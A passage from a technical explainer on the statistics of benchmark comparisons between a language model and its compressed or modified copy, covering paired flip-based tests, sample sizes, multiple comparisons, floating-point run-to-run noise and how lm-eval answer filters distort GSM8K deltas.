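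Singh's counts do give 80% power for the weaker claim that the modified model is no more than *m* points worse. That claim requires only one of the two tests, and for compression it is often all the user cares about. The table uses Singh's median flip rates, and its last two columns include the correction.

| Benchmark | Items available | Median flip rate | No more than 2 points worse | Within 2 points either way | Within 1 point either way |
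|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 11,990 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 1,170 | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 | 6,750 |
| GSM8K | about 1,320 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 6,560 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 | 4,580 |
| IFEval | about 540 | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 | 4,430 |
| GPQA | 448 | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 4,150 |
| HellaSwag | about 10,000 | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 3,850 |
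| BBH | about 6,500 | 4.4% | 681 | 940 | 3,770 |
| MuSR | about 760 | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 2,880 |

At these flip rates, GPQA, IFEval and ARC-Challenge are too small to support any of the three claims, even if the researcher runs every item. GSM8K is large enough to support only the weakest claim. Four of the nine benchmarks can support a margin of one point.

The flip rates are rough. The MMLU-Pro rate is based on five comparisons and the IFEval rate on eight. Much of the MMLU data comes from compressed copies of 2023 models, and newer compressed models tend to flip fewer items. A researcher who has done a pilot run can use the flip rate measured in it in the formula instead.

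The counts are also minimums, because they assume no true difference. If the modified model is actually one point worse and the margin is two points, the true difference is only one point from the margin. On MMLU, the test then needs 8,656 items for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin.

### Flips matter more than difficulty

The number of items a benchmark needs depends on the flip rate rather than on difficulty, because the standard error of the delta contains the flip rate but no accuracy term. GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a median baseline accuracy of 37% against 49% in Singh's data, but it needs about a third as many items. An item that both models get right or both get wrong contributes zero to the average difference, so a benchmark full of questions that neither model can answer is uninformative about the difference but not noisy.

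Kübler and colleagues conclude from this that items unlikely to flip take time to run but add nothing to a test for losses. Removing them increases the delta and shrinks the sample in proportions that leave the test's power unchanged. To find such items in MMLU-Pro, they ran the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times with a little randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which made up almost half of the benchmark. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the flips caused by a 4-bit copy and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

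A score difference on the shortened benchmark isn't comparable with published MMLU-Pro results, and it needs a larger equivalence margin. If half the items are removed and none of them would have flipped, a one-point loss on the full benchmark becomes a two-point loss. The shortened version is most useful for testing many compressed copies of the same model.

### Several benchmarks at once

Most comparisons use several benchmarks, and the results rarely all point the same way. This is how the flips in the Llama comparison divide up (MATH is a set of competition problems):

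| Benchmark | Items | Only baseline right | Only modified right | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | −0.28 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |
| IFEval | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | −2.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | −0.71 |
| MuSR | 756 | 16 | 20 | +0.53 |

Kübler and colleagues give three ways to compute a single p-value from such a table. The pooled test adds up the flips and treats all the benchmarks as one large benchmark, which produced the figure of 0.000017. Every item counts equally, so MMLU-Pro supplies nearly half of the evidence. In their simulations, this test was the most powerful when a modification did a little damage on every benchmark.

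The largest-drop test uses the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss, measured as the surplus of losses over gains divided by the square root of the number of flips. MATH has the highest value, at 101/√795, or 3.6. The highest of six values is often large by chance, so the test repeatedly simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks. The highest value reaches 3.6 in about one simulation in 1,100. This test did best in simulations where performance had dropped on only one benchmark.

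Fisher's method computes a p-value for each benchmark and adds the logarithms. Several moderately small p-values can then be strong evidence together, even if none is convincing alone. The method gives a combined p-value of 0.0004 here, and in the simulations its power was between those of the other two methods.

A cautious researcher can treat a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory this could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, although Kübler and colleagues found that it usually stayed lower. Dividing a benchmark into subjects changes the largest-drop and Fisher results but not the pooled result. Like MMLU's averages, the pooled test can hide the effects of unlearning.

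Equivalence claims have the opposite weakness, because claiming equivalence on every benchmark requires each one to pass separately. If six independent tests each have 80% power, all six will pass only about a quarter of the time, even for two equally good models. The pooled delta of the 8-bit cache lies within two points of zero, but its MATH delta fails the same test because its 90% interval runs from about −2.9 to −1.1.

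### Several modified models at once

Testing many modified copies also produces false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%.

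The correction changes conclusions on real data too. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. With Kurt's thirteen compressed copies and several benchmarks, a few deltas would probably look significant by chance even if no copy had changed. Holm's method controls false alarms as strictly as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and progressively looser thresholds to the others.

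### Items that belong together

The calculations so far treat items as independent. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same problem in several languages. If a modification makes a model misread a passage, the model may get every question about it wrong, and McNemar's test would count that one misreading as several independent changes.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations between items in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of one model's score was 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 times on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios apply to single scores. The correction for a delta may be smaller,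 because subtraction removes the difficulty that a passage presents to both models, but it must be calculated from the differences on each item.

Another remedy is to resample whole groups at random and measure how much the delta varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for fine-tuned models that answer six paraphrases of each question. It keeps each question's paraphrases together because the six answers are not independent.

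### The noise of sampled answers

When a model samples its answers at random, it can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions and not another. If each model answers every question *K* times and the researcher averages the scores, then

variance of the delta = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

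Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions but none of the randomness in each model's answers, so averaging can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant if the researcher treats the runs as independent. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between two and four.

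Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. The researcher has to average the answers to each question before comparing the models, because 1,000 questions answered four times count as 1,000 independent observations, not 4,000. The averages can be fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The researcher can instead use a paired standard error or a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores within each question to see how large a delta chance alone would produce.

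Miller advises against turning sampling off to reduce noise, though this seems easier and is lm-eval's default for GSM8K. With sampling off, a model always gives its more probable answer to a true-or-false question, so it scores 1 if it had a 60% chance of answering correctly and 0 if it had a 40% chance. This removes prediction noise, but the scores vary more from question to question, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce that variation. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, the data variance triples.

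A better option for multiple-choice items is to use the logged probability of the correct answer as the score. If that probability falls from 0.52 to 0.35, the item counts as a partial loss, whether or not the top answer changed. This score is more sensitive than accuracy, but it measures something slightly different and needs its own margin.

### Sources of error that more items do not reduce

Even a correct paired standard error covers only the choice of questions and, when answers are sampled, their randomness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also varied the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the model that graded the answers. In tasks about safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items made the problem worse, because the interval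 narrowed around the result of one grader and one prompt. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

Most of that extra error came from the grading models, which default harness benchmarks rarely use. On MMLU, which was scored with an answer key, the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings. That is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, although a range of 1.4 points is larger than many reported score changes.

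In a before-and-after comparison, prompt wording matters only if it suits one model better than the other. Messing measured a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models as agents working at a command line. Changing the surrounding software shifted models' scores relative to one another, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of 16 neighboring pairs of models, but none once they included this effect. The effect is probably smaller than 3.5 points for a model and its compressed copy. Repeating the comparison with a few different prompts would measure it directly, which is especially useful after fine-tuning.

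### Software that reads harness logs

Existing software can run these tests. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for lm-eval that runs McNemar's test and the three combined tests. Singh's flipeval package handles paired comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads item-level results from lm-eval and from HELM, another harness. The library reports the difference with a 95% interval and a p-value, resamples whole clusters, and corrects for multiple comparisons. The 95% interval can also serve for an equivalence test, because if it lies inside the margin, the narrower 90% interval does too.

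The number of items a planning tool recommends depends on whether it assumes the two models' scores are independent. The standard calculation in evalci does, although a simulation option allows for shared difficulty. For a compressed model, assuming independence inflates the recommended number. Singh calculates that ignoring the pairing would raise the required number of MMLU items from 2,164 to 7,727.

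### What a significant result leaves open

All of these methods treat the benchmark as a random sample from a larger collection of similar questions. GSM8K isn't such a sample, so "similar" roughly means questions the same people would have written if they had kept going. A narrow interval on GSM8K supports a claim about performance on school word problems in that style, but not on a company's invoices.

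A tiny p-value also doesn't show what caused a change. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, with a p-value too small for the software to distinguish from zero. They had run the model in vLLM, and a spot check with a different program showed a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug in vLLM. The score really had changed, but compression probably didn't cause most of the drop.

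An equivalence test can mislead in the same way. The unmodified 70-billion-weight model scored close to zero on MATH because the harness failed to parse its answers, and Kübler and colleagues left that benchmark out. If they had kept it, a modified model with the same parsing problem would also have scored near zero. Hardly any items would have flipped, so the two models would have passed as equivalent in mathematics.

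## Repeated runs of an unmodified model

An unmodified model's answers to some items may change between two runs, even with the same command and sampling turned off. A comparison of two such runs is called a null run. Because the model is the same, any difference is noise or a fault. Null runs therefore show how much of a delta or flip rate could have appeared without any modification.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

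Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Most current models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

| Order | After the first addition | Final result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | about 0.0043 | about 1.0078 |
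| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the first order, the two small numbers are added together and their sum exceeds half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second, each is added separately and is too small to change the total, so rounding removes it. In a 32-bit format (FP32), both orders give the same result.

A language model computes many long sums for every token. A GPU, the chip that usually runs the model, splits each sum among parallel units and combines the parts. The split can depend on the number of prompts in the batch (the batch size), the number of GPUs, the chip type and the serving software. On a single GPU, the factor is batch size, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). Users may not control batch size, because serving software groups requests as they arrive. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this a primary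 reason hosted models seem to answer inconsistently.

The arithmetic is deterministic. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got identical output every time they repeated a prompt on the same chip with the same number format and batch size.

Rounding errors rarely matter when the top token has a wide lead, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another setting, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. Because each token depends on the text before it, the two replies diverged from that point.

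The effect of batch size is hard to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply first differed at token 58 from the reply the model gave when the prompt ran alone. In batches of 32 and 128, the two replies matched.

### Null runs on six benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues ran unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same six benchmarks they used to test the 8-bit cache. Their baseline ran in vLLM on eight H100 GPUs. They repeated the run unchanged, then on one GPU, then on older A100 chips. The table gives the share of items that flipped. BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are the four multiple-choice benchmarks.

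| Change from the first run | MATH | IFEval | Four multiple-choice benchmarks | All items | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56% | 0.55% | 0% | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One GPU | 6.76% | 6.65% | 1.18% | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 chips | 7.36% | 6.28% | 1.46% | 2.73% | +0.14 |

A fourth null run used Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of vLLM. It flipped 2.76% of items and raised the overall score by 0.08 points. None of the four runs showed a significant loss.

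The plain rerun had 331 flips, 328 in MATH and three in IFEval, the two benchmarks on which the model generates its answers. None of the 19,741 multiple-choice items changed, probably because their prompts ran in the same batches both times. During text generation, however, the batch changes whenever a reply ends.

Scores on small benchmarks changed more than the overall score. On the A100 chips, MuSR rose by 0.53 points, or four items out of 756. With the Transformers library, IFEval fell by 0.92 points, or five items out of 541, so the unmodified model would have failed a test that counted any half-point drop as damage.

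A modified model's flip rate is hard to interpret without a null run on the same benchmark. The 8-bit cache flipped 7.25% of MMLU-Pro items and the plain rerun flipped none, so the cache probably caused nearly all of those flips. On MATH, the cache flipped 15.90% of items, but the rerun alone flipped 6.56%. Kübler and colleagues reject fixed flip-rate thresholds altogether, because no theory gives the rate to expect from a harmless change. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of the flips.

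With the cache, the model scored 2.02 points lower on MATH than the baseline, but a software bug forced Kübler and colleagues to run that test on one GPU, while the baseline used eight. The null run on one GPU scored 0.36 points below the baseline on MATH, so the change in GPU count probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

### Two 16-bit formats

Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, another common 16-bit format, on the same chip. FP16 stores numbers more precisely but covers a smaller range. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of replies differed somewhere in their text. Of 59 differing GSM8K replies examined more closely for one small model, 30 diverged at a token where BF16 gave the top two candidates exactly equal scores.

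Different text often leads to the same result. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of problems, yet its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. On 100 GSM8K problems, 19 of its answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the scores were 27% and 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 2% of answers on the same benchmark changed in this way. It scored 66% and used its chat template, while the Qwen model received a bare prompt. The prompt may explain part of the difference, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

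These flips can accidentally enter a before-and-after comparison if the modified copy's files specify a different 16-bit format from the original's and the user doesn't set the same format for both runs.

### Why long reasoning tests vary more

Yuan and colleagues tested two ordinary chat models and two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They ran each model with sampling off under twelve settings, which combined two chip types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the twelve scores, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

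| Model | AIME, BF16 | MATH500, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | MATH500, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

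The top-left figure, which the paper's summary describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst scores. Twelve scores on a 30-problem test with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 20 points. The six settings on A100 chips alone ranged from 36.7% (11 problems solved) to 53.3% (16 problems). In FP32, all six gave 43.3% (13 problems).

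AIME scores vary more between runs than MMLU-Pro scores partly because AIME has far fewer questions. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, while one MMLU-Pro question is worth less than a hundredth of a point. With more questions, answers that change from right to wrong are also more evenly offset by answers that change from wrong to right.

Rounding is also more likely to change the result when the output is longer. It can affect a multiple-choice item scored by log-likelihood only once, but it can change a written answer at any token. In Du and colleagues' tests, the top two tokens were nearly tied at 0.7 to 1.4% of steps. At that rate, a 256-token reply would have two to four near-ties, and a 10,000-token chain of thought would have about a hundred.

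*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows the same contrast on larger tests. When the experimenters scored the same prompt in separate runs, at most 1.5% of items on two short classification tasks flipped. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, up to 9.8% flipped between two runs. The GSM8K score ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% in one set of runs, and this 3.3-point range is larger than many of the differences that papers report between a model and its compressed copy.

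### What it costs to reduce the variation

The most direct remedy is to compute in FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and on AIME it gave the same 13 correct answers under all six A100 settings.

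Another remedy is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) measured one such routine for multiplying matrices at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. Using a batch size of one also helps, but is much slower. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) used this setting and found that most serving programs gave exactly the same score on mathematics, science and coding tests across twelve random seeds, although scores differed between programs by as much as 16.6 points.

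A repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of how well the model performs in normal use. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME every time with sampling off, but averaged about 54% with sampling on and 64 answers per problem.

Averaging over sampled answers reduces the noise and tests the model the way people usually run it. On the six A100 settings in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME score was 5.44 points for a single run without sampling, 1.72 with 16 sampled answers per problem, and 0.37 with 64. Going from 16 to 64 should only halve the noise, so the 0.37 is probably slightly low by chance. In FP32, the same increase lowered the standard deviation from 1.18 to 0.74.

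The difference between scores before and after a modification includes noise from both runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 5.44 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. A modification that doesn't affect capability would then appear to raise or lower the score by more than 7.7 points about a third of the time. With 16 answers per problem, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.4 points.

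Sampling 16 answers to each of 30 problems requires 480 long replies per model, and sampling 64 requires 1,920. Evaluators can save work by averaging repeated runs only where it matters. Kübler and colleagues note that in fall 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index used ten runs of the 30-problem AIME 2025 and one run of MMLU-Pro.

A model's score can change between runs even when it is averaged over many answers. When Kübler and colleagues reran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B with 24 answers per problem, its AIME 2025 score rose from 64.44% to 65.41%.

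### Calling a modification lossless

If an unmodified model's score varies from run to run, a modified model could count as lossless when its score stays within that variation. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) propose this definition for quantization in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They argue that developers usually recommend sampling with their open-weight models, and that with the recommended settings even unmodified models' results vary by about 1% of their value.

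They call a compressed model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the sampling variation. A stricter standard, distribution-lossless, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. At each position it adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for every token:

overlap = Σ min( *p*(token), *q*(token) )

Here *p* is the original model's probability and *q* is the compressed model's. If the original assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the compressed model assigns them 0.57 and 0.43, the overlap is 0.57 + 0.40 = 0.97. Helcig and colleagues generally require an average overlap of at least 0.99. Their method met the task-lossless standard at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight and the stricter standard at about 5 to 6.6 bits.

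The test for "task-lossless" is looser than the definition. A model passes if it keeps at least 99% of the baseline's performance on average over seven scores, each the mean of three runs. The seven scores come from only five datasets, because GSM8K and IFEval each count twice. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compressed to 3.59 bits, passes with 99.1%, even though its MMLU-Pro score fell from 70.78 to 68.25. Even if a fifth of the answers had flipped, the standard error on a benchmark that large would be about 0.4 points. The loss of 2.53 points is about six times that, so it is almost certainly real. The average stayed above the threshold because of small gains on IFEval and smaller losses elsewhere.

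A strict version of the definition, applied to each benchmark separately, would catch this loss, but the permitted loss would depend on how noisy the test is. A drop of several points on AIME would pass with a single run but fail with 64 answers per problem, even though the model would be the same. Running fewer repetitions would thus make the standard more lenient. A margin based on the model's intended use doesn't have this flaw.

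Run-to-run noise averages out over many questions, while damage from compression does not. A one-point loss in accuracy may be smaller than the noise in one benchmark run, but over a million similar questions it means about 10,000 more wrong answers.

Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for telling nearly lossless models apart. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. On GSM8K, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B scored slightly above the original but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. The length of a reply to the same question varied by about 19% between runs, but the increase was still detectable in a paired comparison across 1,319 problems. The distribution-lossless copy showed no such increase.

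A modified model's score can be within the noise even when its answers are less stable than in a null run. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.04 points above the original, a smaller change than in two of the four null runs. But it flipped 8.71% of the items, about three times as many as any null run did.

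## Changing the scoring, the prompt or the software while the model stays fixed

A null run measures how much scores vary when nothing is changed on purpose. Other experiments keep the model fixed but change one part of the measurement, such as the filter that extracts the answer, the prompt, the output limit or the program that runs the model. These changes can affect a score much more than rounding errors do, and can make a modified model look damaged or improved when it is neither.

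Singh found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 23.2% on 1,000 GSM8K problems with lm-eval's strict-match filter and 56.6% with a more lenient filter on the same replies. The model often ended a reply with a line such as `#### $18`, which strict-match fails to match because it requires a number right after the hash signs. Strict-match found no answer in 617 replies, and a second extraction program scored 336 of those as correct. lm-eval does delete dollar signs, but only from text that the filter has already extracted.

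### When a scoring error cancels

A delta compares two scores from the same filter, so the filter's mistakes might seem to cancel. Suppose that *p* is the share of problems a model really solves, and *q* is the share of its correct answers that the filter rejects. Leaving aside wrong answers that happen to pass,

score = *p* (1 − *q*)

delta = *p*(modified) × (1 − *q*(modified)) − *p*(baseline) × (1 − *q*(baseline))

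If *q* is the same for both models, the delta is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *q*), so it has the right sign but is too small. In Singh's run, the strict score was about 41% of the lenient one. At that ratio, a compressed copy with the same *q* that lost ten points would appear to lose about four under strict scoring. A copy that lost four points would appear to lose 1.6, and with enough items it could pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

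If *q* differs between the models, the delta also includes the change in writing habits. A copy that solved the same number of problems but wrote the dollar sign half as often would score about 40%, which would look like a gain of almost 17 points.

*vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports a case in which the sign of the delta depends on which of lm-eval's two filters is used. The paper tested FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B with small added components that let each token skip some layers, on average 8 of 32. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, FlexiDepth scored 5.53 points below the original model with flexible-extract and 5.31 points above it with strict-match.

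| | Original Llama-3-8B | FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-match finds no usable answer | 271 replies (20.5%) | 121 replies (9.2%) |
| Flexible-extract picks the wrong number | 0 replies | 38 replies (2.9%) |

The original model often leaves out the hash signs or puts a dollar sign after them, which lowers its strict-match score. FlexiDepth does this less often, but it sometimes adds a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and flexible-extract then takes 95 as the answer.

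Da and colleagues therefore scored both models with a composite rule, which uses the strict-match answer if there is one and the flexible-extract answer otherwise. This rule handles FlexiDepth's confidence lines correctly and still accepts the original model's unmarked answers. Under it, the loss is 3.26 points. The difference between −5.53 and −3.26 is about 30 problems, so most of the 38 misread replies must have been correct. The composite figure is probably the most accurate of the three, because the two kinds of failure never occur in the same reply. The rule still makes occasional mistakes, since in tests under load strict-match extracted a wrong number from up to 0.6% of FlexiDepth's replies even though the last number was right.

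In another part of the same study, the extraction errors did cancel. Da and colleagues tested whether their serving software lowered FlexiDepth's accuracy beyond the loss from skipping layers. FlexiDepth writes in much the same way whichever program runs it. Strict-match failed on 121 replies with each program, and flexible-extract misread 38 with one and 39 with the other. The estimated effect of the software was −0.38 points with flexible-extract, +0.15 with strict-match and −0.23 with the composite rule, each with a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either way. All three intervals include zero, so none of the rules shows a clear effect of the software, although two of them give opposite results when FlexiDepth is compared with the original model.

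### Two more audits of the answer filter

In *ZIP2ZIP++*, Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026) retrained models to read and write a shorter encoding of text, in which one token can stand for up to four ordinary ones. Their baseline was the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the encoding. For Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), the encoded version scored 21.5% on GSM8K under the strict rule, 15.7 points below the baseline's 37.2%. Under a combined rule almost identical to Da and colleagues', it scored 67.8%, 6.9 points below the baseline's 74.7%.

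Geng and colleagues attribute the extra loss to formatting, because the retrained models often reach the right number without writing the hash signs. They also concede that keeping to a format is part of following instructions, and the encoded model did worse on IFEval too. The strict score would matter to a company whose software looks for the hash signs, but it mixes arithmetic with formatting, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Geng and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the combined score fell by 1.8 points and the strict score rose by 4.1.

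The last-number rule failed badly on their larger baseline, a Phi-3 model with 14 billion weights. In 275 of its 1,319 replies, the model answered the question and then went on to an unrelated problem, so the last number came from the wrong problem. The baseline scored 49% with the last-number rule, 66% with the strict rule and 70% with the combined rule. The encoded version scored about 69% with either the last-number or the combined rule. A researcher who used only the last-number rule would have reported a gain of about 20 points from an encoding that probably had little effect on GSM8K performance.

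*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. It compared two ways of shrinking the model's attention cache to a quarter of its 16-bit size. The uniform method stored all keys in 4 bits and all values in 2. The tailored method gave more bits to the parts of the cache where errors had changed the model's predictions most. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to an uncompressed cache on 1,119 GSM8K problems.

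| Method | Strict-match | Flexible-extract |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.1 | −5.1 |
| Tailored | −4.4 | −5.3 |
| Tailored minus uniform | −3.3 | −0.2 |

In this version of GSM8K, strict-match requires the phrase "The answer is". Under that rule, the uniform method appears to barely lower the score and to be clearly better than the tailored one. Under flexible-extract, both methods lower the score by about five points, with almost no difference between them.

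Lu and colleagues had already repeated the strict comparison on 1,119 other problems, and the tailored method again scored lower, by 2.5 points (p = 0.013). Flexible-extract gave a gap of exactly zero on the same problems. Repeating an experiment on new questions reduces the risk of a chance result, but this repeat had the same scoring fault as the original. However, Lu and colleagues computed the flexible scores only after learning that the strict rule was failing, and the 95% intervals still include differences of about two points either way.

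### Finding the answer in a chain of thought

Answers are harder to extract from reasoning models, because a reply may consider several answers before settling on one. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored five open-weight reasoning models with several extraction rules. The table shows the GSM8K scores for three of the models.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
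|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval's strict-match | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| lm-eval's flexible-extract | 33.3 | 19.3 | 85.1 |
| Prompt asks for a set format | 93.5 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| Search for many phrasings of "the answer is" | 89.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

Jo and colleagues' own method, Answer Regeneration, gives the model the question and its full reply, followed by "Answer:", and scores the short answer the model then writes.

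The last two models in the table come from the same base model, which Alibaba and DeepSeek each trained further. DeepSeek's version leads by almost 66 points under flexible-extract, trails by 8.5 under the phrase search, and ties under regeneration. Comparing the two models with lm-eval's two filters would therefore show very little about their arithmetic.

On MMLU, the choice of rule changed the ranking of the three Qwen3 models. A strict rule put the 8-billion-weight model first, and the phrase search put the 14-billion-weight model first. Regeneration put the largest model first with 87.1%, followed by 85.0% and 83.3% for the smaller ones. Jo and colleagues see this order as a sign that regeneration measures ability better, but that is weak evidence because it assumes the result it is meant to support. Their human check is more convincing, because regeneration matched their own reading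 far more often than the rules did in 300 replies where the two disagreed.

Researchers who use regeneration in a before-and-after comparison have to choose which model restates the answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them, which suggests that Qwen3-8B corrected some of them. But if the original and modified models each restate their own answers, damage from the modification can also affect the restatement. Using the same small model to restate both sets of answers at least treats them alike.

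### Prompts and chat templates

The form of the prompt can matter as much as the filter. In Biderman and colleagues' 2024 paper, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on ARC when the full text of the options was compared, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options and only their letters were compared. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and newer models may react differently. Small changes of wording within one prompt style seem to matter less. An MMLU score varied by only 1.4 points across Messing's four wordings, and Jo and colleagues saw no significant effect from changing the option labels or the "Answer:" prefix.

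In 2026, Singh measured the effect of the chat template, again on the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The baseline GSM8K run used the template, three worked examples in a single message, and flexible-extract. It scored 57.5% on 200 problems. The baseline MMLU run used no worked examples and scored 41.5% on 400 questions.

| Change in the measurement | New score | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate |
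|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: strict-match filter | 12.0 | 91 | 0 | 45.5% |
| GSM8K: each example in its own turn | 51.5 | 30 | 18 | 24.0% |
| GSM8K: template off | 47.5 | 42 | 22 | 32.0% |
| GSM8K: template off, five examples (lm-eval's defaults) | 49.5 | 38 | 22 | 30.0% |
| MMLU: template off (lm-eval's default) | 46.0 | 33 | 51 | 21.0% |

Ten 4-bit copies of this model flipped an average of 28.7% of the same GSM8K items and 19.9% of the MMLU items, so changing the template altered about as many results as compressing the model did. The changes in score are less certain because the samples are small. With 200 items and a flip rate of 24%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the six-point drop from splitting up the examples could be chance. The ten-point drop from turning the template off is 2.5 standard errors. Singh tested only one small model and calls the study exploratory.

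The second row matters because turning on the chat template in lm-eval 0.4.12 also automatically moves each worked example into its own turn of the conversation. In Singh's test with three examples and the template on, the score was 51.5% with the examples in separate turns and 57.5% with them kept together.

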